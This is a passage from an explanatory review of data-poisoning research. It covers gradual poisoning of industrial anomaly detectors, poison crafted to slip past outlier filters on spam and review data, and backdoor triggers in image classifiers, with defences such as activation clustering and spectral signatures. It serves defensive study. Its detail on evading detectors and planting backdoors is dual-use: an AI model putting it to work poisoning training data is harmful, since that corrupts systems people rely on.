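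The isolation forest was the most stable, but it missed 42% of attacks even with clean training data. PCA was also stable, unlike in the Abilene results. The Abilene attacker added traffic designed to turn PCA's directions, whereas Ozbek and colleagues chose recorded attacks at random or by their closeness to the average. The SWaT results suggest that PCA can tolerate attack data that ends up in an archive by mistake. They are weaker evidence about a deliberate attacker, as the researchers acknowledge.

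Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) studied gradual poisoning of a detector that retrains while the industrial plant it monitors is running, in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. The attacker controls one water-level sensor and wants to report false levels so that the plant overfills or drains a tank. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the sensor readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the readings from those numbers. It raises an alarm if the largest reconstruction error across all sensors stays above a threshold for a whole time window.

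The detector retrains only on data that has not raised an alarm. This excludes sudden changes, but small changes get through, and each one can make the next look less unusual. The researchers tested seven attacks against detectors that modelled sequences of 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings. The simpler of their two poisoning methods hid the attack in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the other hid it in 20. Two attacks changed the reported level by only a millimetre per second. At the default threshold, one or two poisoned samples, each a stretch of false readings, were enough to hide them.

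These results assume an attacker who knows the detector's parameters and its retraining schedule. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), an extended study, also tested poison prepared against one type of neural network on another type. The second network's error on the attack fell by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack.

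*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), an earlier version of the research, reported that an autoencoder withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the SWaT data. The later version reached a less reassuring conclusion with the same kind of detector and the same dataset, so the result seems to depend heavily on the details of the experiment. In the later version, changing the threshold or the sequence length sometimes determined whether poisoning succeeded.

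A working plant also reacts to false readings, an effect that recorded data cannot show. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues simulated a chemical plant in which automatic controllers opened and closed valves in response to the false values. This caused abrupt changes in other signals, which could set off the detector, and the poisoning sometimes risked shutting down the plant before the intended attack. To avoid these problems, the researchers had to train separate models to predict the plant's response.

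### Slow drift and sudden attacks

The joint information sheet from the NSA and its partners advises operators to treat gradual changes as more likely to be drift and "abrupt and dramatic" ones as more likely to be an attack.

This rule is useful against attackers who have little time. Someone who edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot, or who has access to a company's data feed for one night, can't spread the poison over months. A sudden change is also worth investigating quickly, whatever its cause, because the model will learn from it at the next retraining.

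But many sudden changes have innocent causes. The agencies' examples of drift include a switch from miles to kilometres and a company merger, both of which can change the data overnight. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) lists abrupt drift, in which the distribution changes instantly, alongside two slower kinds. If a pipeline has 20 sudden faults a year and one sudden attack, fewer than 5% of its sudden changes are attacks.

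An attacker can also defeat the rule by moving slowly. Operators who followed it would probably have dismissed the three-week Abilene attack as growth in traffic. Retraining only on data that raised no alarm makes the problem worse, since it removes sudden poison and leaves the gradual kind. In their SWaT study, Kravchik and colleagues found that with unlimited time they could make the detector accept almost any attack on artificial signals, but they considered this impractical in a real plant because natural drift would make the poison ineffective and an operator would have longer to notice it.

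Recent work suggests that a drift alarm alone is poor evidence of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested a drift detector on a model that monitors networks of connected devices while attackers poisoned the model's training data. Only a small share of the alarms coincided with poisoning, and the paper warns against treating drift as proof of an attack. Attackers can also target the drift detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied attacks on malware classifiers and drift detectors used together, and found that the same attacks affected the two differently. An operator therefore can't assume that a drift detector is safe because the classifier withstood an attack, or the reverse.

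The cause of a change may be more informative than its speed. If a tank's reported level rises slowly, an operator can check whether the measured inflow and outflow explain it. A second level sensor beside the first is less useful because an attacker who can reach one can probably reach both, as Kravchik and colleagues point out.

### Limiting how far the baseline can move

A defender can also keep old baselines for comparison. Suppose a mail provider compares the average length of each night's 10,000 messages with the average for a stored baseline of 10,000 messages. Message lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.71 words. The provider raises an alarm when the difference reaches three standard errors. An attacker increases the average by 0.25 words a night, or 15 words over 60 nights. The table shows what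 the provider would find on night 60.

| Profile used for comparison | Expected difference | Standard errors | Chance of an alarm that night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous night | 0.25 words | 0.35 | 0.4% |
| 7 nights earlier | 1.75 words | 2.5 | 30% |
| 30 nights earlier | 7.5 words | 10.6 | nearly 100% |
| Frozen before the attack | 15 words | 21 | nearly 100% |

The chance of a false alarm is 0.27%, so the comparison with the previous night is almost useless here. The frozen baseline detects the change easily, but it would react the same way if customers started writing longer messages. Drift may eventually make it useless. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study in which this happened to a detector trained on the older of two datasets collected at different times from the same testbed.

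As a compromise, the provider can keep updating its main baseline but also compare each batch with several past periods to catch slow changes over a week or a month. Each extra comparison adds false alarms, though, and someone has to decide which slow changes are legitimate. An attacker who stays within normal month-to-month variation may still escape notice.

The provider could also cap how far the baseline moves in each update. With a limit of 0.1 words a night, moving it by 15 words would take at least 150 nights. However, the baseline would adapt just as slowly to real changes. If a large new customer raised the average by 15 words, the provider would face months of false alarms unless someone approved a larger update.

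A simple calculation shows how far an attacker could move an average without such a cap. Suppose a detector flags any record farther than a distance *R* from the average of past data, and the attacker's records stay just inside that limit. If the average covers *n* clean records and keeps every accepted record, *m* poisoned ones move it by about

*R* × ln(1 + *m*/*n*)

Moving the average by 3*R* would take about 19*n* poisoned records. If the detector instead uses a running average that gives each new record a weight of 1/*n*, the same shift takes only 3*n*. A baseline that gives old data less weight adapts faster to real changes but is easier to poison.

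These figures assume that every new record is poisoned. If clean records keep arriving around the original average, they pull the running average back. When the attacker controls a share *p* of the new records, the two effects balance once the average has moved by

*R* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

At *p* = 10%, the attacker can't move the average by more than about 0.11*R*, however long the attack lasts. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012) concludes that poisoning this type of detector works when nothing constrains the attacker, but that suitable external constraints put a strict upper bound on the attacker's gain. The paper considers limits on the attacker's share of the traffic and on the false positive rate. A limit on the share is little help against a hijacked sensor, since every reading from that sensor can be false.

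For industrial detectors, Kravchik and colleagues tested more direct changes. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, on a scale where the normal range of each sensor is 1, increased the number of poisoned samples needed and made many attacks fail. They could lower it to 0.05 on the SWaT data without causing false alarms, but this might not be possible in a noisier plant. Longer sequences also helped. One attack needed a single poisoned sample when the detector used sequences of 2 readings, but 15 when it used sequences of 30. The average F1 score for detecting all attacks fell slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with sequences of 40.

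They also ran two detectors in parallel on artificial signals, one with sequences of 2 readings and the other with sequences of 22. The attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to get the larger of two test attacks past the first detector alone, 5 to get it past the second alone, and 62 to get it past both together. The defender has to train and run both detectors and deal with false alarms from either one.

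## Removing outliers from spam and sentiment training data

Developers of text classifiers often have a fixed collection of labelled examples, so they can check every record before training. A common form of data sanitization is to discard the records with the highest anomaly scores. Researchers have tested this method on two public datasets in particular: Enron, with 4,137 training emails labelled as spam or legitimate, and IMDB, with 25,000 training reviews labelled as positive or negative.

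Each record is a list of word counts, covering 5,116 words in Enron and 89,527 in IMDB. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight for every word. To label a record, it multiplies each count by the word's weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above or below zero. After training on clean data, it mislabels about 3% of new emails and 12% of new reviews.

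### Five ways to score a record

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters that cover the main approaches. In the table, *x* is a record's list of word counts and *y* is its label, +1 or −1. The class centre *μ*_y is the average of all records with label *y*, and *w* is the classifier's list of weights.

| Filter | Score | Records it removes |
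|---|---|---|
| Distance | ‖*x* − *μ*_y‖ | Those far from the centre of their class |
| Line | Size of (*μ*₊ − *μ*₋) · (*x* − *μ*_y), ignoring its sign | Those far from their class centre along the line between the two centres |
| Neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | Isolated ones |
| Loss | max(0, 1 − *y*(*w* · *x*)) | Those that a model trained on the whole dataset fits badly |
| Projection | ‖*x* − *VV*ᵀ*x*‖ | Those with unusual combinations of words |

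The distance and line filters can disagree. Suppose the average spam email contains "free" four times and "meeting" once, while the average legitimate email contains "free" once and "meeting" five times. An email labelled as spam contains "free" eight times and "meeting" four times. Its distance from the spam centre is √(4² + 3²) = 5, but its line score is 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so the line filter keeps it. Another email labelled as spam has the same counts as the average legitimate email, so its distance is also 5, but its line score is 25. The scores differ because the line filter counts only differences from the spam centre that lie along the line between the two centres, while the distance filter counts differences in every direction equally.

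The loss is zero if the classifier labels a record correctly by a large enough margin, and it rises steadily as the record moves from there towards the decision boundary and past it. The projection filter makes much the same calculation as the Abilene traffic detector, but it uses word counts instead of traffic volumes. The columns of *V* are the main directions.

Koh and colleagues set each filter to discard the 5% of records in each class with the highest scores, even if the data contain no poison. In their Enron experiments, the attacker added up to 124 emails, equal to 3% of the clean total. With all 124 added, the filter removes about 213 emails. At least 89 of these are clean, and all 213 are clean if the filter misses all the poison.

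### Attacks that ignore the filter

Outlier removal works well against attackers who don't expect it. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested it on Spambase, a collection of emails, and on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. They built a separate detector for each class from trusted records, then discarded any new record that scored above a chosen percentile of the trusted scores. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and chose poison to do as much damage as possible, regardless of how unusual it looked.

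The table shows the share of test examples the classifier got wrong, with no defence and with a filter that measured each record's distance to its fifth-nearest trusted record. The filter's threshold let through 99% of the trusted records. The amount of poison is given as a percentage of the clean training set, so 20% corresponds to *p* = 16.7%.

| Data and defence | No poison | 5% added | 10% added | 20% added |
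|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, no filter | 11.2% | 16.0% | 17.4% | 19.5% |
| Spambase, neighbour filter | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| MNIST, no filter | 3.7% | 8.7% | 21.0% | 39.1% |
| MNIST, neighbour filter | 3.9% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

On Spambase, the filter removed essentially all of the damage, and it lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points when there was no attack. On MNIST, it removed most of the damage, but the attack still nearly doubled the error. Extreme records have more influence on a linear classifier, so an attacker who cares only about damage chooses extreme values, which made the poison easy to find.

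Flipping labels at random is a cruder attack, but it was harder to detect. When Paudice and colleagues did this to Spambase emails at the 20% level, the error rose to 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one. The filter prevented less than half of the increase in error because a real email with the wrong label is often close to other emails with that label.

The local outlier factor, which also appeared in the SWaT comparison, gave the lowest error on Spambase but was the worst of the five detectors on MNIST. Its error on MNIST was 15.5% at its strictest setting and the highest level of poison. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of estimating how densely records are packed when they have hundreds of features. Their training sets had only 200 emails and 800 images, so the exact error rates may not hold for larger datasets.

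### A limit on the damage from any attack

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore calculated a limit on the damage from any poison that passes a given filter. They studied the distance and line filters together and assumed that the attacker knows the clean data and the defence.

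The argument starts with any candidate set of weights *w*. Whatever the attacker adds, no poisoned record can cost this candidate more than the worst record that the filter allows. With *m* poisoned records and *n* clean ones, the candidate's total loss, divided by *n*, is therefore at most

*U*(*w*) = (average loss of *w* on clean data) + (*m*/*n*) × (largest loss of *w* on any record that passes the filter)

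Training selects the weights with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss can't be higher than the candidate's. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean records alone can't be higher than *U*(*w*) either. This holds for every candidate, so the defender can search for the one that gives the lowest limit.

Suppose a candidate has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data, *m*/*n* is 0.03, and the worst record that passes the filter has a loss of 2. The limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. Every misclassified record has a loss of at least 1, so the poisoned model gets at most about 11% of clean records wrong. If a record with a loss of 20 passes the filter, the limit rises to 0.65, which guarantees only that the model gets at most about 65% of clean records wrong.

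For the calculation to hold, the training set must be large enough for the loss on clean training data to be close to the loss on new data, and removing clean outliers must not change the model much. The limit also applies only to models with a convex loss, for which training can't get stuck in a poor solution. This excludes most neural networks. Because the calculation requires clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to assess defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

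The results were reassuring for two image datasets, MNIST (only the ones and sevens) and Dogfish (1,800 training images of dogs and fish). With class centres computed from clean data and poison equal to 30% of the clean training set, the limit on the error was 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish. None of the attacks the researchers tried raised the error on either dataset above 4%.

The text datasets were much less secure. On IMDB, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used class centres computed from clean data. The limits for Enron and IMDB were also too high to certify either dataset as safe. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute IMDB's weakness to its many irrelevant words, which give an attacker more ways to alter a review without the filter removing it.

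In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for data that follow bell curves. They proved that linear classifiers can resist poisoning without any defence if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can choose only from a small set of possible records. A developer can estimate the first two properties before deciding how much to rely on a filter.

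### How poison moves the centre of a filter

In practice a developer may have only the mixed data from which to compute the class centres. Suppose a class has 970 clean records, and the filter removes any record more than *r* = 10 from the centre. An attacker adds 30 records, all just under 10 from the centre in the same direction. The new average lies at

(970 × 0 + 30 × 10) / 1,000 = 0.3

from the old one. In general, poison placed just inside the radius moves the average by about *p* × *r*, where *p* is the attacker's share of that class.

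A filter centred on the new average moves with it. It now accepts records up to 10.3 from the original centre on the attacker's side, but only up to 9.7 on the opposite side. An attacker who anticipates this can place the poison slightly farther out, which moves the centre again. The movement stops at *r* × *p*/(1 − *p*), the same limit as for the running average in the previous section.

| Attacker's share of the class | Shift of the class average if the filter stays on the clean centre | Shift if the filter follows the data |
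|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03*r* | 0.031*r* |
| 10% | 0.10*r* | 0.11*r* |
| 30% | 0.30*r* | 0.43*r* |
| 50% | 0.50*r* | 1.00*r* |

At 3% the extra movement is negligible, but it grows quickly with larger shares. Steinhardt and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed the centres from poisoned data. When the poison was at most 5% of the size of the clean set, they could still certify both image datasets. At 30%, the error reached 40% on the MNIST digits and 22% on Dogfish, compared with at most 4% when the filter used clean centres. The poison had moved one centre far enough to change the direction of the line between the centres, so the line filter no longer measured the difference between the real classes.

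A trusted reference set can prevent an attacker from moving the filter, but the attack on IMDB succeeded even when the filter used centres computed from clean data.

### Enron and IMDB with an attacker who expects the filter

Koh and colleagues designed attacks to get past all five filters at once, since an attacker may not know which one the developer uses. They ran each filter separately on the mixed data, trained a classifier on what remained, and measured its error. The table shows the result for the filter that gave the lowest error, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data (*p* = 2.9%).

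| Dataset | Error after clean training | Error after poisoning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Enron | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | 12% | 29% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST, ones and sevens | 0.7% | Little change |

About 30% of the Enron training emails are spam, so a program that called every email legitimate would be wrong about 30% of the time on similar mail. The poisoned classifier, with an error of 24%, is only slightly better. The results in the lower rows are less certain, because the researchers tried only two filters on the ten digits, and for Dogfish and for the ones and sevens they tried only the least effective of their three attacks.

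The filters failed because they check each record separately, while the classifier learns from all of them together. Clean emails differ from the average in many ways, and most of these differences cancel out. The poisoned emails all differ in the same way, so their effects add up even though each email is within the normal range. The neighbour filter flags isolated records, so it misses poisoned ones added as a group. The loss filter misses poisoned records if they have already changed the model, because the model then fits them well and their loss is low.

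Having many features makes the problem worse. The table shows how far an attacker with *p* = 3% of one class could move that class's average when every feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 and a distance filter lets through 95% of clean records.

| Number of features | Filter radius *r* | Shift of the class average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.07 |
| 784 (as in MNIST) | 29 | 0.9 |
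| 5,116 (as in Enron) | 73 | 2.2 |
| 89,527 (as in IMDB) | 300 | 9.0 |

The radius grows with the square root of the number of features, because small deviations in thousands of features add up to a large distance. The attacker can put all of that distance into one direction. If the two class centres were 4 apart, a shift of 2.2 would cover more than half the gap. The line filter would block a shift along the line between the centres, but it leaves thousands of other directions open, and the classifier has a weight for every word. Real word counts are less extreme than this example, since most words are rare and vary little.

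The way the classifier learns also contributes. Finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is computationally very hard, so developers instead minimize losses such as the one in the table of filters. These losses have no upper limit, so a single record can count for much more than one mistake. If training could minimize the number of mistakes directly, poison equal to 3% of the clean data could add at most 3 percentage points to the error on the clean training records. The best rule for the clean data would make at most one extra mistake per poisoned record, and training would never choose a rule that made more mistakes overall.

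Koh and colleagues doubt that outlier detection would stop poisoning even with a perfect statistical model of the clean data, because for many common distributions an attacker can skew the averages using only plausible records. They see more promise in methods with mathematical guarantees, such as repeatedly removing the records that most influence the model and retraining it. None of their five filters tests for unusually tight groups of similar records, so a check for near-duplicates might catch some of the poisoned records, although an attacker who expected the check could try to vary them.

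### How much the attacker needs to know

The attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data, the emails used to test the classifier, and the training procedure. A real spammer would rarely know all of this, so the headline figures are for a worst case.

Koh and colleagues removed some of these advantages in further tests on Enron. When the attacker didn't know the test emails, the error from the strongest attack fell from 23.7% to 19.0%, and the error from the weakest fell from 18.3% to 10.9%. When the defender used a different training algorithm or loss, the attacks remained effective against four of the five filters, but the loss filter prevented much of the damage. A developer can therefore gain some protection by keeping the training procedure secret, but only with the loss filter, and a determined attacker may be able to work out the procedure.

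Developers might also try stronger regularization, a penalty on large weights that limits how much any one record can influence the model. On Enron with the distance filter, this generally led the classifier to make more mistakes on clean emails, because it became less able to fit both the clean emails and the poison. With the loss filter, stronger regularization sometimes helped, because it raised the loss on some of the poison enough for the filter to remove it.

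Ordinary filters do stop careless attacks. Koh and colleagues found that their filters defeated all the existing attacks they tried. An attacker who could only flip labels raised the error on Enron by about 2 percentage points, even when the developer used just the distance filter. This is a good reason to run a filter that takes little computation, but the attacks that evaded the filters took little computation too. The fastest reached an error of 17% on Enron after 27 seconds on two processor cores.

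The experiments provide less evidence about modern neural networks. All the classifiers were linear, and the attacks relied on the attacker predicting exactly what model the training would produce. A neural network trained twice on the same data can end up with different weights, so poison that works once may fail the next time. Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would still work in that case. Developers can also apply outlier filters to a neural network's internal representations instead of word counts.

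### Attacks and defences from 2025 and 2026

Later research has weakened the objection that an attacker must know which filter the developer uses. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict a number, such as those used to monitor aircraft engines. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and balances the damage from each poisoned record against the risk of detection. The same attack got past several published defences, and in some cases the defended model performed worse than an undefended one. The researchers focused on linear models but also tested neural networks.

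Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also argue that attackers may prefer to use more poisoned records and make each one less conspicuous. If thousands of sensors share one security flaw, taking over another sensor takes little extra effort. A defence tuned for a few extreme records is badly suited to this kind of attack. Most of the defences they discuss also require the developer to know *p*, which is unrealistic, and a wrong estimate can harm the model whether or not there is an attack.

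Their own defence, BayesClean, does not require an estimate of *p*. It uses a model to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, then uses that uncertainty to decide which records to reject. A reading that differs from the prediction by 5 units is suspicious if the model's estimated error is about 1 unit, but unremarkable if it is about 10. The researchers report that BayesClean improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and the number of poisoned records is significant.

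*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) found similar weaknesses in defences for malware detectors. With no defence, its attack succeeded in 92% of cases on average when the training labels came from a group of 13 antivirus products. Some defences lowered this rate for particular detectors, but most combinations of detector and defence left it close to the undefended level. The paper attributes this to most defences being designed to find poison that has unusual representations, unusual losses or a consistent trigger.

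*TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a new filter, argues more generally that an attacker can optimize away whatever feature a detector relies on. The paper also rejects fixed removal rates, such as the 5% in the Enron experiments, and says a defence should work out how much to remove from each dataset.

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) define poisoning mathematically and argue that any attack that works must leave a statistical difference between the clean and poisoned data. Their Conformal Separability Test is designed to detect this difference in a practical amount of computing time, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

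This doesn't contradict the Enron results, because a collection of records can differ from clean data even when every record in it looks normal. The test needs a data source that was clean at some earlier time, and it is proven only to do better than guessing. Esfandiari and colleagues report much better detection rates in practice, close to those of the best existing detectors, but they tested it on images with planted triggers. These experiments don't show whether the test would detect 124 carefully chosen emails among the 4,137 in Enron.

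## Finding backdoored images in a model's internal representations

The word-count filters failed partly because they checked each email separately, while the poisoned emails all changed the classifier in the same way. Defenders of neural networks can look for that shared effect directly. A network turns each image into a long list of numbers, called the image's representation, before it chooses a label. Since 2018, researchers have used these representations to look for groups of backdoored images.

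The usual test case is CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training images in each of ten classes. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) put a small mark, sometimes a single pixel, on copies of images from one class, such as planes. They labelled the copies as another class, such as birds, and added 250 or 500 of them to the training set. Networks trained on this data classified 92% to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, as a network trained on clean data does. But they assigned between 74% and nearly 100% of marked test images to the attacker's chosen class.

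Adding 250 images poisons only 0.5% of the training set but 4.8% of the bird class. The detectors below examine one class at a time, so *p* in this section is the poisoned fraction of the target class unless otherwise noted.

### Why the pixels look normal

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, these numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated images are typically about 20 apart:

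0.25 × √(2 × 3,072) ≈ 20

Changing one pixel from black to white moves an image a distance of only √3 ≈ 1.7, which is easily lost among the ordinary differences between images. The false label also doesn't help much, because images of planes and birds overlap heavily in their pixel values. Tran and colleagues ran their detector directly on the pixels and found the signal too weak.

Training amplifies the signal because the network has to label marked planes as birds while still labelling ordinary planes as planes, and the mark is the only consistent difference between the two groups. The network's response to the mark therefore grows until it outweighs everything that indicates a plane. This moves the representations of all the marked images in a similar direction, away from those of real birds.

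### Activation clustering

Activation clustering tests whether the images in a class form two separate groups. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the untrusted data and record each image's representation in the last hidden layer, just before the output. They sort the representations by class and compress each one to ten numbers. They then use the k-means algorithm to split each class into two clusters, placing each image in the cluster with the nearer centre.

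K-means returns two clusters even if the class is clean, so the defender also needs a way to recognise poison. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- **Retraining.** Train a new network without one of the clusters, then use it to classify the images in that cluster. Divide the number that receive their given label by the number that receive the most common other label. A result below 1 indicates poison. In the experiments, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5.
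- **Size.** Flag a cluster that is much smaller than the other. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, but two of the ten that the researchers examined split 30% to 70%.
- **Separation.** Compute the silhouette score, which is higher when the clusters are compact and far apart. Clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and poisoned ones 0.09 to 0.33, so the ranges overlap slightly.

On MNIST's handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the model's internal representations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no errors on road signs or on Rotten Tomatoes movie reviews. The attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive movie reviews and labelled them negative. One cluster held 479 reviews whose most typical words included "good", "fun" and the signature, so a person could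 quickly recognise the attack.

After finding the poisoned images, a developer can correct their labels and continue training the model instead of training a new one. On MNIST, this took 14 passes through the corrected images, compared with 80 through the full dataset for a new network. The error on a mixture of clean and poisoned test images fell from more than 31% in every class to less than 2%.

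These attacks used fairly large amounts of poison. It made up 10% to 33% of the affected classes in most tests, and the road-sign backdoor didn't work at 10% or less. The researchers did not test CIFAR-10. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering separates the images poorly on that dataset when the trigger is a single pixel.

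### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for one unusual direction instead of two clusters. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison, and record the representation *h*ᵢ of each image in one of the later layers.
2. Take one class, compute its average representation *μ*, and subtract *μ* from every *h*ᵢ.
3. Find the direction *v*, with length 1, along which the centred representations vary most.
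4. Give each image the score *τ*ᵢ = [(*h*ᵢ − *μ*) · *v*]², its squared distance from the average along *v*.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other classes, then train a new network on what remains.

The direction *v* is the first one that principal component analysis (PCA) finds. The Abilene traffic detector also used PCA, but it treated the main directions as normal and flagged traffic they didn't explain. Here the main direction is suspicious because a group of poisoned images can spread the class's representations out along it.

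The table shows the share of marked test images that the network assigned to the attacker's class before and after the removal. The last column gives the same share for a network trained only on clean data, which also makes a few of these mistakes.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
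| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The filter missed 57 of the 250 images in the first row, too few to maintain the backdoor. In these examples, the attacks that worked best were also the easiest to find, which fits the idea that a strong response to the mark creates the signature.

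The method discards many clean images. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned images removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of these are clean. The retrained networks were still 92% to 93% accurate on ordinary images.

To test whether a class with very different members would confuse their methods, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of pets, and Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9. Detection remained almost perfect in both cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a network does not need to separate images that share a label, but has already learned to distinguish the poisoned images' true class from the target class.

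### How large the gap has to be

Tran and colleagues proved that the method works when the poisoned representations are far enough from the clean ones on average. Let *μ*_clean and *μ*_poison be the two averages, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

‖*μ*_clean − *μ*_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / *p*

Under this condition, some threshold along *v* has less than a share *p* of the clean images above it and less than a share *p* of the poisoned images below it. (This version assumes unlimited data. For a finite training set, the researchers replace the 6 with 10 and also require enough images.)

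The proof first shows that *v* points roughly along the gap. If the gap has length Δ, the poison adds *p*(1 − *p*)Δ² to the variance of the class in that direction. With *p* = 5%, σ = 1 and Δ = 12, this is 0.0475 × 144 ≈ 6.8. If both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, the total variance along the gap is 7.8, so the gap is the direction of greatest variance.

The other part shows that few images from either group lie on the wrong side of the threshold. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, guarantees that at most a fraction *p* of a group lies more than σ/√*p* from the group's average in a given direction. If the two groups' averages are several times that distance apart, a threshold can fit between the groups.

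| Attacker's share of the class | Smallest gap that the proof covers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |

The guarantee therefore requires a larger gap when the attack is smaller. This helps explain the observation by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST that sanitization works better against backdoors when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and real attacks may not meet it. Tran and colleagues published statistics for marked planes labelled as birds. If there were 500 of these planes, which fits the other published figures, the gap was about 68 units. The largest standard deviation among the clean birds was about 17 units, so the gap was about 4σ, while the proof requires 8.1σ. The method has worked in such cases in experiments, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

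### SPECTRE

The direction of greatest variance can also be unrelated to the poison. Suppose clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, perhaps because some photographs are much brighter than others, and 1 in another. An attacker with *p* = 5% shifts the poisoned images by 8 in the second direction. This raises the variance there from 1 to about 4, still far below the variance of 100 in the first direction. Spectral signatures would therefore score every image by brightness and miss the poison.

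*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by rescaling the representations so that clean images vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. In the example, the first direction then has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, so the poison stands out in the second.

The rescaling has to use the variance of the clean images alone. If the defender used the variance of the mixed data, both directions would have a variance of 1 and the difference would disappear. SPECTRE therefore estimates the average and covariance of the clean images with robust statistics, which remain accurate when a small share of the data is corrupt. (The covariance describes how much the representations vary in each direction and how these variations relate.) *Antidote*, the defence for network traffic, used medians for a similar reason.

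Robust estimation needs many more images than dimensions. In these experiments each representation had 4,096 dimensions and a class had only about 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first reduces each representation to its *k* main directions. With *k* fixed at 20, the method removed none of the poison in its worst test, and with *k* fixed at 100 it removed 4%. SPECTRE instead tries many values of *k* and keeps the one that makes the suspected poison stand out most. This removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst test.

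The final score considers several directions at once. If *g*ᵢ is the whitened representation of an image, *C* is the covariance of all the whitened data and *I* is the identity matrix, the score is

*τ*ᵢ = *g*ᵢᵀ*Qg*ᵢ / Tr(*Q*), where *Q* = exp[4(*C* − *I*) / (‖*C*‖ − 1)]

Replacing the 4 with 0 would score images by their squared distance from the centre, weighting all directions equally. Replacing it with a very large number would count only the top direction, as spectral signatures does. In a test with 500 poisoned images, using only the top direction left 118 of them in the data, while using 4 left none.

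Hayase and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with trucks labelled as deer. In some attacks, they divided the poisoned images into three groups, each with a different coloured pixel, and used all three pixels together at test time. The table shows how successful the attacks were after each defence.

| Trigger pixels | Poisoned images | No defence | Clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
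|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94% | 82% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89% | 90% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 63% | 84% | 83% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99% | 96% | 97% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 91% | 91% | 37% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 62% | 55% | 35% | 0.0% |

In the third row, clustering and spectral signatures made the attack more successful. A filter that removes clean images and leaves the poisoned ones increases *p*. The clustering column only roughly indicates how well the original method works, because Hayase and colleagues removed a fixed number of random images from one of the clusters.

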